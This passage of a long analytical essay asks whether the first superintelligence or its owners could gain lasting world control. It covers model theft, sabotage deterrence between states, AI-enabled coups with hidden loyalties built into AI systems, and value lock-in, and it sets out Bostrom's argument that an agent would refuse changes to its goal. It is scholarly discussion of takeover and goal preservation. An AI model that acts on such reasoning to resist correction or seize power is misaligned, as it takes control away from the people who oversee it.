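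Theft could shrink a lead much faster than ordinary competition. Suppose a developer is four months ahead of a rival and its AI is doubling in capability every week, so that it is about 130,000 times as capable as the rival's. If the rival steals a copy, needs two weeks to get it running and has as many chips as the developer, it will then be two weeks behind, and the developer's AI will be four times as capable as the rival's.

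Rivals may not have time to steal the leader's work, though. Kokotajlo thinks that spying and leaks will probably not speed up as much as AI research, because they depend on people and institutions that change slowly. A spy who needs a year to get a job at a laboratory might be useful in a five-year takeoff but useless in a six-month one. He therefore thinks a decisive lead is probably more likely with AI than in earlier technological revolutions, although he is unsure whether this effect outweighs the tendency of leads to shrink when everybody speeds up.

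Employees who change jobs take less with them than a thief does, but they move often and usually legally. An engineer can save a new employer months by telling it which methods worked and which expensive experiments failed. He can't carry a trained model in his head the way Slater carried the designs for spinning machinery. His new employer would still have to train its own model, and his knowledge would soon be out of date if his former colleagues were making a year's progress every month.

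A rival may also know how to build something but lack the means. By 1945, spies had given the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, but the Soviets did not test their own until 1949, partly because they had to find uranium and build a reactor to make the plutonium. Similarly, a country that stole a superintelligence but had a tenth as many chips as the first developer could run only a tenth as many copies.

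## Whether a lead could become control over everyone else

A country with the best AI and plenty of chips to run it on would still face other countries' armies, some of which have nuclear weapons. However long its lead, it would need methods that work against armed opponents, and time to use them before those opponents respond, to gain a decisive strategic advantage over the rest of the world. It would also need factories to produce whatever its AI invented, and the will to go through with it.

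### What a leader would still need

Nuclear missiles are the hardest obstacle. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of military superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could wreck a rival's power grid or defeat its army, but the rival could still destroy cities in return. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could prevent that retaliation too, perhaps by finding every mobile missile launcher and using submarine-tracking sensors and missile defences like those Aschenbrenner imagines.

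Those defences would have to be nearly perfect. If a rival has 300 warheads and the leader has an independent 99 percent chance of stopping each one, three will get through on average, and the chance of stopping them all is only about 5 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of stopping all 300, the leader would have to miss no more than about one warhead in 3,000 on average. A cyberattack on the rival's launch system might disable everything at once, but the leader could never rehearse it on the real system, so it would have to risk its own cities on an untested plan.

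An AI might design a better interceptor in an afternoon, but someone would still have to mine the metal and build the assembly line. Forethought guesses in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that soon after human-level AI, the world's stock of machines and buildings could double in about a year. At that rate, a thousandfold expansion would take ten years, and rivals could watch it by satellite. A leader could save most of that time if it gained control of existing factories, perhaps by persuading or deceiving the people who run them.

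### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. For the four years in between, the United States had a weapon that no other country could match or confidently defend against, but it did not take over the world.

The United States had only two atomic bombs at the end of 1945, nine in the middle of 1946, thirteen a year later and about fifty in the middle of 1948. A team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. In May 1949 a committee of American officers assessed a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that it would kill as many as 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. They did not think it would make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. The Soviet Union had just won a war in which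 it lost about 27 million people.

The Americans also tried to bargain with the monopoly. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, they would have given up their bombs once an international authority was running and its inspectors were at work. The Soviets wanted the bombs destroyed first. The plan passed the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not get past the Soviet veto in the Security Council.

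A few prominent people wanted to use force. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union. He usually argued for threatening the Soviets with war unless they accepted international control. The mathematician John von Neumann was more eager to attack.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that the United States might have been able to form a singleton by threatening or attacking its rivals, or by negotiating a world government with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. He attributes its restraint mostly to moral rules and aversion to risk. Those surely mattered, but the officers' report suggests that a less scrupulous government would also have struggled to form a singleton, because it lacked the means for most of the period.

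The United States also had less time to use its nuclear monopoly than it thought. In September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. A president who had waited for a bigger stockpile before issuing an ultimatum would have waited too long without knowing it.

The American atomic monopoly shows that being first with a powerful weapon doesn't automatically bring control. It is much weaker evidence about superintelligence, because an atomic bomb can't help anyone make more bombs. If the United States had also had a machine that could find cheaper ways to make plutonium, design better bombers and locate the Soviet laboratories, its small stockpile might have held it back for only a few months.

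### A few hundred Spaniards

Daniel Kokotajlo prefers precedents in which the smaller side won. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later he held the Aztec capital. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 men. In the same period Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized a chain of ports that gave Portugal a hold on Indian Ocean trade.

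Kokotajlo argues that the Europeans' technology was better, but not overwhelmingly so. Armoured men could still be killed, and gunpowder was scarce. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his weapons and the training to use them, then gone home. The Europeans also had experience. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been building forts around Africa for decades. They were good at judging whom to recruit and which promises they could get away with breaking. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI would not have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined. Somewhat better strategy, propaganda and drone software might be enough, along with human followers who did what it advised.

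Disease weakens this argument. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed the new emperor and much of the population. An epidemic had probably killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac a few years before Pizarro's expedition, and two of his sons then fought a civil war. Kokotajlo replies that disease did not help Albuquerque in Asia, and that an empire that had lost 90 percent of its strength would still have been far stronger on paper than a few hundred Spaniards. One critic doubted that a society that loses 90 percent of its people can keep even a tenth of its strength, since its chain of command also collapses.

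Local allies matter more for the comparison with AI. By Kokotajlo's count, about 98 percent of the army that Cortés led was native. Many of these soldiers came from Tlaxcala, a state that had been fighting the Aztecs for generations and saw the Spaniards as a way to beat them. Kokotajlo reasonably counts the recruitment of allies as evidence of skill, but it also means that a large coalition overthrew the Aztecs and its smallest member ended up in charge. That could happen with AI if enough people hated their rulers or one another and thought they could use it for their own purposes.

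Capturing a capital is also much quicker than gaining control of everyone. The last Inca stronghold held out until 1572, and an independent Maya kingdom lasted until 1697. Albuquerque took ports but never controlled the interior of India, and he failed to capture Aden in 1513.

A better precedent for an AI company may be the British East India Company. At Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive's force of about 3,000 men defeated an army many times larger, mainly because one of the enemy's commanders, Mir Jafar, had agreed beforehand to change sides. Eight years later the company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes. But Parliament gradually took control of the company, and in 1858 the British government took over its territories.

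A technological lead is harder to turn into control when rivals know about it and have time to respond. The Aztecs did not know that Spain existed until its soldiers arrived, and they had no time to copy its weapons. Japan had a few decades to respond after American warships appeared in 1853, and it used that time to build a modern navy. Governments today can follow the development of AI, and they can build, buy or steal it. But we can't infer from these cases how people would do against an opponent that could plan much better than they could, because both sides in the historical cases were human.

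### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues think that no state could turn an AI lead into domination because its rivals would stop it first. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

If the United States openly began a project to build superintelligence and dominate the world, China would have two reasons to stop it. If the Americans kept control of the machine, they could dictate terms to China, and if they lost control, the machine might kill everyone. China might start with espionage, reading the developers' messages and learning where the important computers are. It could then bribe or blackmail an employee to corrupt the training data, or make the chips fail slightly more often. Training is unpredictable even without sabotage, so the developers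 might blame bad luck. If that didn't work, China could openly attack the cooling system or a nearby power station with malicious software. Its next step would be to fire missiles at the data centre, and after that it could threaten targets that had nothing to do with AI.

The project would be hard to protect. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, no above-ground data centre can currently withstand hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as normal construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and saboteurs could attack during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if every government understands this, none will expect a bid for monopoly to succeed, even without a treaty.

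They don't think the standoff would stay stable on its own. They want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate, to build large data centres far from cities, and to keep chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes. Inspectors could check that a data centre was only running ordinary services. An AI might do the inspecting and report only whether the site was complying. Their model is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable to the other.

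The plan has a serious timing problem. A dangerous AI project may be harder to detect than a missile launch because it can look much like a chatbot company, and the same data centre can serve customers in the morning and be used for secret research at night. Under the more explosive assumptions about AI research, software could improve a thousandfold in about three months. In that case, a rival would have to notice, agree on what it was seeing and act within weeks. Inspections would help, but a government close to winning would have the strongest reason to obstruct them.

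Sabotage may also delay a project without stopping it. The Stuxnet worm, which Hendrycks and colleagues use as an example, destroyed roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran later had many thousands more. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein put far more people to work on a secret weapons programme. An AI developer can keep copies of its models elsewhere, so destroying a data centre would reduce its computing power but not necessarily erase its progress. A delay might still be enough if the rival used it to catch up, though the threat of sabotage would encourage the leader to hide its work.

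The threat may not be believable either. In the nuclear standoff, a country threatens to retaliate if attacked, whereas under MAIM it threatens to strike first, and its target may still have a working nuclear arsenal. History also counts against it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It decided not to, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The United States had also left the Soviet programme alone in the 1940s. In both cases, the strongest country in the world let a hostile power acquire weapons that could eventually destroy American cities. Covert cyber sabotage is much more plausible than a missile strike on Texas, but the damage is also easier to repair.

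### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, agree that a rival might attack, but see this as a reason not to start the race. They grant the assumptions of people like Aschenbrenner that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. But they argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

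A lead would be decisive only if it increased military power too suddenly for others to catch up and could defeat their nuclear deterrents. A nuclear-armed rival that saw this coming might judge a limited attack on data centres or chip factories less dangerous than waiting. The leader could avoid this risk if its rival didn't understand what was at stake, but then the rival wouldn't be racing and the leader wouldn't need to beat it. The leader could try to keep the project secret, but a project of that size is hard to hide. The rival might also hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close for either side to slow down and make its machine safe. Spying could let the rival keep up, but if it couldn't steal the research, it would have more reason to attack.

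The leader would also have to keep control of the machine it built, because a machine that could defeat every army would be catastrophic if it escaped. The sudden progress that would give the leader a decisive advantage would also leave very little time to develop safeguards, and even less during a race.

If the superintelligence obeys orders, whoever gives them will have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. If the race was meant to protect liberal democracy, giving a small group irresistible power without effective checks would be a poor way to do so.

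Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They call it a trust dilemma. These are the payoffs to one country in their illustration:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 10 | 0 |
| You race | 2 | 1 |

If you are sure that your rival will hold back, you do better by holding back too, which gets you 10 instead of 2. If you are sure that it will race, you do better by racing, which gets you 1 instead of 0. If p is the chance that it holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better whenever p is above one-ninth. Even inspectors who were wrong fairly often could provide that much confidence.

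This result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If that payoff were 9, a country would need to be more than 50 percent sure that its rival would hold back before doing the same. At 9.9 it would need to be about 91 percent sure, and above 10 it would race even if it trusted its rival completely. A president who thinks his engineers can control the machine, and who does not expect China to bomb them, may well put winning above 10. Katzke and Futerman's argument is strong against someone who accepts their three dangers and wants to race anyway, but it will not persuade someone who disputes those dangers.

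Katzke and Futerman are also fairly optimistic about inspection. They think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI because it would need the very largest data centres and because the rest of the economy would not depend on it until it succeeded. But the companies that build the most advanced AI now use their largest data centres for commercial products as well as research. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that better software, or training spread over many sites, would make verification harder.

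### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might be able to dominate the world without attacking anyone. Forethought considers whether the leader in AI could simply get so rich that nobody else mattered. At present, rich countries tend to grow at similar rates, so their relative sizes change slowly. But if machines can do all the work, a country can spend its output on more machines, which produce more output, and a bigger economy may then grow faster than a smaller one. The essay uses this formula for a country or group of countries that does not trade with outsiders:

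Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the output it starts with, k is a constant, and t is the time that has passed. Suppose that one bloc starts with 60 percent of world output and grows by 3.4 percent in the first year. The other starts with 40 percent, so it grows by only 2.3 percent. The larger bloc's share rises to 67 percent after 15 years, 86 percent after 27 years, and 98 percent a few months before year 30. In year 30 the larger bloc's output would be infinite, so the formula has to fail before then, but the smaller bloc might already be irrelevant.

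Trade makes this harder to do alone. The United States has about a quarter of world output, and if other countries kept trading freely, they would outgrow it. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output. Forethought thinks this is possible. Britain's share rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable rise would give the United States about 70 percent. The United States and its allies already have more than half.

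They would also have to live without imports they can't easily replace. If a break in trade cut everybody's output by two-thirds, an economy that doubled every year would recover in about nineteen months. A government might accept that loss in exchange for permanent supremacy, or threaten to break off trade to get better terms.

Forethought considers copying the strongest objection to the idea that a lead could become control over everyone else. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would profit greatly from, for example, telling German workers how to build robots in German factories. The robots, and much of the knowledge of how to make them, would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop its companies from making very profitable sales, including to democratic allies. A commenter on the LessWrong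 copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied that leaks would become rare once AIs did all the sensitive work, because no human would know the secrets and no human spy could be hired to do that work. That is persuasive about research, but a foreign buyer can still learn how a robot is made by taking it apart.

An alliance might also hesitate because some of its members could later outgrow the rest. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought thinks that a shared ideology might hold such a group together, and that a single country could use its government to stop part of its economy from breaking away.

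The essay deliberately leaves out military intervention, which is a large omission. A country whose share of the world economy was heading towards zero would have much the same reason to sabotage its rival as one that feared a superweapon. But it might find it harder to decide when to act, because the rival would be breaking no rules and getting only slightly richer each month.

One company would find this much harder than a country would. In Forethought's example, a company buys $1 trillion of factories and machines and has nine months before a competitor matches its AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake it, the company would have to double its equipment every month. The author first guessed that doubling would take a year, but later thought that faster doubling was more plausible if AI software had already improved enormously. The government would also have to allow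 all this, even though such a company could soon equip an army.

### Taking one country from the inside

A group could also try to seize control of a government. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into the city, but the special forces they were counting on would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed in three days. Dictators need thousands of soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and some may refuse.

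AI could remove this protection. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, describe three ways it might help a small group seize power. Leaders could replace soldiers and civil servants with machines loyal only to them. Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that others use without knowing about them. Or a few officials could keep exclusive access to an AI that is better than any human expert at designing weapons, planning and hacking. They expect the most likely plotters to be leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officers, and warn that established democracies would also be at risk.

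A coup would need a much smaller lead than conquering the world, since the plotters would face their own colleagues rather than foreign nuclear forces. A head of state would also start with legal authority over the army. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties, giving several organizations access to the best ones, and having the government buy critical systems from more than one supplier. These measures are useful only while AI does a limited share of a government's work, because if AI systems already run the army, it may be too late to find out whose orders they follow.

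A coup would give the plotters control of one country, and other countries could still oppose them. But it might make it easier for that country to outgrow the rest of the world. An elected American government that tried to stop technology from spreading would face objections from exporters, allies and voters, while a small group with a bureaucracy of obedient machines could ignore those objections.

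### What governments are doing now

The United States and China are competing over AI but have also started to talk about it. They held a first discussion of AI during trade negotiations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Two days after that report, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced that they would hold another round in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The United States calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name isn't evidence that either side is preparing for the kind of machine Bostrom described.

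Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Bessent also said that America had to stay ahead in the race, and Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

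This is very weak evidence about whether a lead could bring control. A government would want its rival to promise restraint whether it expected to dominate the world or feared an accident. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China but still licenses some, including Nvidia's H200. That would be strange if officials were convinced that chips would soon decide who ruled the world, though they may believe this and be giving in to commercial pressure. Nobody has openly attacked a rival's data centre to stop it from building superintelligence, but if a government were quietly corrupting another country's training runs, the public would probably not know.

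## Whether the outcome could be permanent

Whoever gained control of the world could decide what happens to the cosmic endowment only if their choices lasted for millions or billions of years. Anyone who expects a machine's choices to last that long has to explain why its rule would not end as earlier regimes did.

### Why past regimes ended

Oliver Cromwell ruled England as Lord Protector until he died in 1658. His son Richard took over, could not control the army, and resigned within nine months. In Russia in 1917, soldiers in Petrograd refused to go on shooting at crowds and joined them, and the tsar abdicated within days. The Nazis spoke of a thousand-year Reich, but foreign armies destroyed their regime after twelve years.

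An institution can also survive while its values change. The Catholic Church, which is older than almost any government, condemned lending at interest for centuries, but the Vatican now has a bank. New technology can cause such changes, as the printing press did when it helped Protestantism spread.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman discuss most of these causes in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an essay they finished in October 2022. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that AGI would let a ruler remove nearly every cause of instability.

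Removing only one cause of a regime's collapse would not be enough to make it permanent. Caplan treated succession as the main cause, but Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators apparently lose power for other reasons before old age would remove them, so Stalin would still have needed loyal guards even if he had not aged.

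### Why an agent would keep its goal

In 2003 Bostrom gave a reason to expect a superintelligence to keep its main goal. Suppose its top goal is X, and it could change itself to want Y instead. It would judge this option, like any other, by how much X would result. Wanting Y would lead it to produce less X, so it would refuse the change. In the same way, a mother would refuse a pill that made her stop caring about her children and feel happy about it, because she judges the pill by what it would do to the children she loves now.

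The argument applies only to agents with a clear top goal. Bostrom pointed out that humans may not have one, since their drives and ideals compete and change with their circumstances. For this reason, he recommended building a superintelligence with an explicit goal. Developers train their AIs instead of giving them an explicit goal. If a trained AI's values are a mixture of habits and rules of thumb, as human values seem to be, learning something new might change them.

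Even an agent with a clear top goal may have a reason to give it up. Suppose a machine wants only paperclips, and an army will destroy it unless it rewrites itself to want staples just as much. It should accept, because refusing would mean no paperclips at all. A machine with no rivals left would never face such a threat, so Bostrom's argument is strongest for that kind of machine.

A machine could also lose its goal by accident while improving itself. If it redesigned itself 50 times during a takeoff, and each redesign had a 2 percent chance of changing its goal without its noticing, the original goal would have only a 36 percent chance of surviving. A machine that ruled the world could spend a century testing each new version, but one racing a rival could not. The first superintelligence might therefore take over the world with a goal its makers never gave it, even if they had made no mistakes.

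### Copies that outvote their errors

People have mostly passed on their values through teaching and writing, which leave a lot out. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of cloning. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a future institution could store whole minds instead. These might be simulations of its founders, or AIs that had spent years learning exactly what the founders wanted.

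A computer can copy such a mind exactly and repair the copies when they decay. Suppose that each stored bit, a 0 or a 1, has a 1 percent chance of flipping in any year, which is far worse than real hardware. Someone keeps three copies, compares them once a year, and corrects any copy that the other two outvote. The vote goes wrong only if at least two of the three copies flip in the same year, which has a probability of

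3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

So three copies reduce the chance of an error from one in 100 to about one in 3,400, and more copies reduce it much further. The table shows the results for a mind of ten trillion bits, roughly the size of a large AI model today.

| Copies | Chance of a wrong vote, per bit per year | Wrong votes expected in a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^−2 | 10^20 |
| 3 | 3 × 10^−4 | 3 × 10^18 |
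| 11 | 4 × 10^−10 | 4 × 10^12 |
| 21 | 3 × 10^−17 | 320,000 |
| 31 | 3 × 10^−24 | 0.03 |

With 31 copies, the mind would have about a 97 percent chance of lasting a billion years without a single wrong bit. Engineers have codes that achieve the same reliability with much less storage.

This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. Keeping them far apart prevents one meteorite from destroying them all, but it doesn't protect them against a flaw in the software they share. If there is a one-in-a-million chance each year that somebody finds such a flaw and alters every copy at once, the mind has practically no chance of lasting a billion years, however many copies there are.

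### A constitution with its own police

MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes how a dominant country might fix its constitution forever. It would train an AGI to enforce the constitution and store copies of the AGI in many places. Robot soldiers and police would obey the constitution and stop anyone from building robots that didn't. If people disagreed about what the text meant, the government could start up the original AGI and ask it. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

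The ghosts would have trouble with new questions. If a digital citizen made a million copies of herself, Madison would have to decide whether she now had a million votes. He would first need to learn a lot about digital people, and what he learned might change his mind about voting in general.

For hard cases, Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting many fresh copies of the judge, explaining the facts to each in a different order, and having the copies discuss the case. If their answers depend on the order, something has gone wrong. This would catch random errors, but an argument persuasive enough to convert one copy might convert them all. A ruler who feared this could ban the argument, or even stop all progress in philosophy and technology. If the ruler stopped technological progress too early, nobody could leave the Earth before the Sun made it uninhabitable in about a billion years,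 and almost all of the endowment would go to waste.

Hanson doubts that immortality would keep values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he points out that companies, cities and nations can live indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal. He adds that software is also immortal, but it "rots". The software comparison only partly supports him. A program from 1985 may no longer run because the computers around it have changed, but it still contains exactly the same instructions. A ruler could likewise preserve its values exactly, but would have to keep updating the machines that acted on them.

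A ruler would also have to deal with opponents. In his note on singletons, Bostrom wrote that one might last forever if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies could prevent internal challenges. Finnveden and colleagues add that if loyal machines did all the essential work, strikes and mutinies could not bring down the government. It would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival power, or escaping into space.

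In the extreme case, the government could assign one AI to watch each person. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain. At that price, watching eight billion people day and night would have cost $700 trillion a year, about seven times the world's output. But the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. After a hundredfold fall, the same surveillance would cost about 7 percent of 2022 output, and a smaller share of future output, since AGI would probably make the world much richer.

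The secret sceptic Caplan describes at the top of the party would be easier to expose if the official were an AI, because testers could put thousands of copies through staged crises and examine their internal workings for signs of lying. MacAskill thinks a dictator might not need to watch ordinary citizens, because most of them would probably be AIs that the dictator could design to support the regime.

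Finnveden and colleagues claim that, once AGI exists:

1. People could preserve very detailed values far into the future without losing any information.
2. With enough investment, they could build institutions out of AGI that would faithfully pursue those values until something outside stopped them, or until the values themselves called for stopping.
3. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

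They are less sure that the AIs would stay loyal than that the institution could store its values and defeat its enemies. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, is more cautious. In his Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls lock-in one of the weakest parts of his argument and his own main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

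The essay by Finnveden and colleagues supports only part of the first-superintelligence claim. They assume that somebody already dominates the world, so they give no reason to think that the first superintelligence would dominate it. They also think human-level AI would be enough to lock in values, so a coalition of governments could lock in its own before anyone had built a superintelligence.

### Distance, aliens and evolution

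A ruler on Earth would wait more than eight years for an answer from the nearest star, and tens of thousands of years for one from most of the Milky Way. By the time it heard of a rebellion, the rebels might have settled a thousand more stars. So before its colonists left, it would have to make them want to obey, as Bostrom proposed. Finnveden and colleagues would also give every expedition a fixed procedure for settling disagreements if two branches later met.

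Any method of keeping colonies loyal would have to work extremely well. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so if each had a colony and only one colony in a billion rebelled, there would still be about a hundred rebel colonies. If they rebelled after loyal colonists had settled everything else, they would have nowhere to expand. A single rebel colony at the frontier during the first wave of settlement would be much more dangerous, because it could race ahead and claim everything beyond.

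If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, late rebels could not conquer their neighbours, but the ruler could not retake the rebel systems either. The ruler would then no longer be a singleton, but nearly every system would still be run according to its values, so its choices could last much longer than its control over all of them.

Hanson argues that even a power that dominated our civilization for a very long time would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so "forever" is the wrong word for its dominance. Finnveden and colleagues consider aliens the most likely threat to an otherwise stable order, but think first contact is probably billions of years away. A choice that lasted until then would still affect an enormous number of lives. If settled stars are easy to defend, meeting aliens might stop the order from expanding without overthrowing it.

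An evolutionary psychologist raised a different problem on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Could a permanent global totalitarian state ever be permanent?*. A species evolves as it reproduces, so a tyranny could be permanent only if its subjects got no better at resisting it over tens of thousands of generations. But evolution favours resistance only if those who resist leave more descendants. If the ruler caught every rebel, evolution might favour obedience instead, just as thousands of years of living with humans have made dogs tamer than wolves. The ruler's own machines would not evolve at all if the ruler corrected every copying error.

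### Does influence fade?

Most attempts to control the distant future have failed. The kings of ancient Egypt, for example, set aside farmland to pay priests to bring food to their tombs forever, but the offerings to King Khufu stopped about two thousand years ago. Some people conclude from such failures that the effects of everything we do now, except preventing extinction, will "wash out".

MacAskill replies that the past was unstable for reasons that may not last. Rulers died, could not choose their successors' values, and faced new inventions and foreign rivals. He compares history to a roulette ball, which bounces unpredictably before settling into one slot. Finnveden and colleagues add that even a small chance of entering a state the world could never leave becomes large over time. If the chance were one in a thousand per century, the world would almost certainly enter such a state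 within a million years. But that might happen 300,000 years after the first superintelligence, which would then have had very little influence on the outcome.

MacAskill thinks it could happen much sooner because a ruler doesn't need perfect control at the start. A world government that was secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, then use those twenty to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether the government lasts depends on how fast its risk of losing power falls from one period to the next. If the risk was 10 percent in the first period and halved with each longer period, the government would have about an 81 percent chance of lasting forever. If the risk stayed at 10 percent per period, only about 6 percent of such governments would last a billion years, and all of them would fall eventually.

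The people with the most influence over the long-run future might then have lived long before any superintelligence. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may already have influenced the far future, since their constitution has preserved some of their liberal values for over two centuries. If the United States built superintelligence first and had its machines enforce those values, James Madison would have done at least as much as the machines to decide the future.

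MacAskill also thinks that people who worry only about extinction and AI takeover can't consistently believe that the effects of everything else fade over time. An AI that killed everybody would probably build its own civilization. Anyone who thinks this would be worse for the distant future than a human civilization already accepts that events this century can affect how good a civilization is, as well as whether one exists. He sees no strong reason to have a view about which of those civilizations would be better, but not about whether it would be better for the United States or China to dominate the world.

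Even human extinction might not leave this part of the universe without a civilization. If most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a new civilization on Earth. If no species did, he gives aliens about an even chance of eventually settling the region. These guesses imply only about a 25 percent chance that human extinction would leave it empty. He doesn't claim to know the probabilities precisely, but they make extinction look less special than the objection assumes.

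### Lock-in by agreement

Several powers could make their arrangements permanent without any of them winning. If the United States and China each had a superintelligence and neither could defeat the other, they could jointly design an AGI to enforce a treaty and make sure that every military robot in both countries obeyed it. Each side would need to verify the goals of the other's machines, which nobody can yet do. If that became possible, both countries might prefer such a treaty to an endless arms race.

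A balance of power might last without a treaty. MacAskill considers a future in which star systems are so easy to defend that whoever gets one can keep it indefinitely. If each system went to whoever reached it first, the groups with the most ships at the start would own most of the galaxy, whereas an auction would give most of it to the richest groups. The owners might trade afterwards, but the final result would still depend heavily on the initial division. A first superintelligence with a fifth of the ships might get a fifth of the stars and have no control over the rest.

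Lock-in could also make a singleton impossible. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of many independent groups sending colonists in different directions, who become too scattered for anyone to coordinate them again. The singleton hypothesis would then be false, because the division among many powers would be permanent.

Competition could also make values permanent. Hanson expects that in a stable universe, rivalry would make some values more common until most of the survivors shared the most competitive ones. He thinks this would happen much faster if central authorities had the power to regulate competition. MacAskill had suggested that humanity should keep its options open and perhaps spend centuries reflecting before doing anything irreversible. Hanson worries that an authority strong enough to protect this long reflection could also impose its own values, a danger he thinks MacAskill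 overlooked in his book.

### Losing influence with no winner

Humanity might also lose control of its future without anyone seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well largely because they need people. About 60 percent of American output goes to labour, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, which most of them earn by working. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers who will follow orders, and even a destructive ideology has to keep enough followers alive to spread it.

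AI could remove these needs one at a time. A company that lets AI make its decisions may beat one that waits for human managers, and a government that automates its army may feel safer than one that doesn't. Businesses would probably start with teams of people and AIs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that even these teams could produce work that departs from human values and still drive out people who work alone.

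Attempts to fix one problem could make another worse. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and voters respond by taxing AI companies to give everybody an income. People would then depend for their food on a state that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries whose governments live on oil revenue and so have less reason to listen to their citizens. People might stay comfortable but have no say, or machines might bid up the price of land and energy until people could not afford to live.

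*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, argues that humans could simply tax AI income at more than 50 percent. Its author expects economic power to become concentrated among some humans, but doesn't expect all humans to lose it. Another critic argued that an AI that was really on its owner's side would help the owner avoid ruinous competition. Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, answered that this depends on how difficult it is to coordinate. People may be fine if coordination is easy, but if it is difficult, they might end up in ruinous competition even if they fully understand the danger.

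Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the theory includes only the kinds of feedback that make things worse. People who expect AI to ruin them may organize against it, and the resulting conflict could change the course of AI long before they lost their influence. This seems right about the early stages, when a general strike would still hurt. Kulveit and colleagues have a better case about the later stages, because a government with automated police might be able to predict a protest and prevent it.

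The timing also affects whether the loss would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic way to regain their influence. A century without influence would not qualify if people could still vote the machines out or switch them off. In Kulveit and colleagues' argument, the loss becomes irreversible only with something like the automated police of a dictatorship. Even then, perhaps only the exclusion of humans would be permanent, while the machines went on competing and changing.

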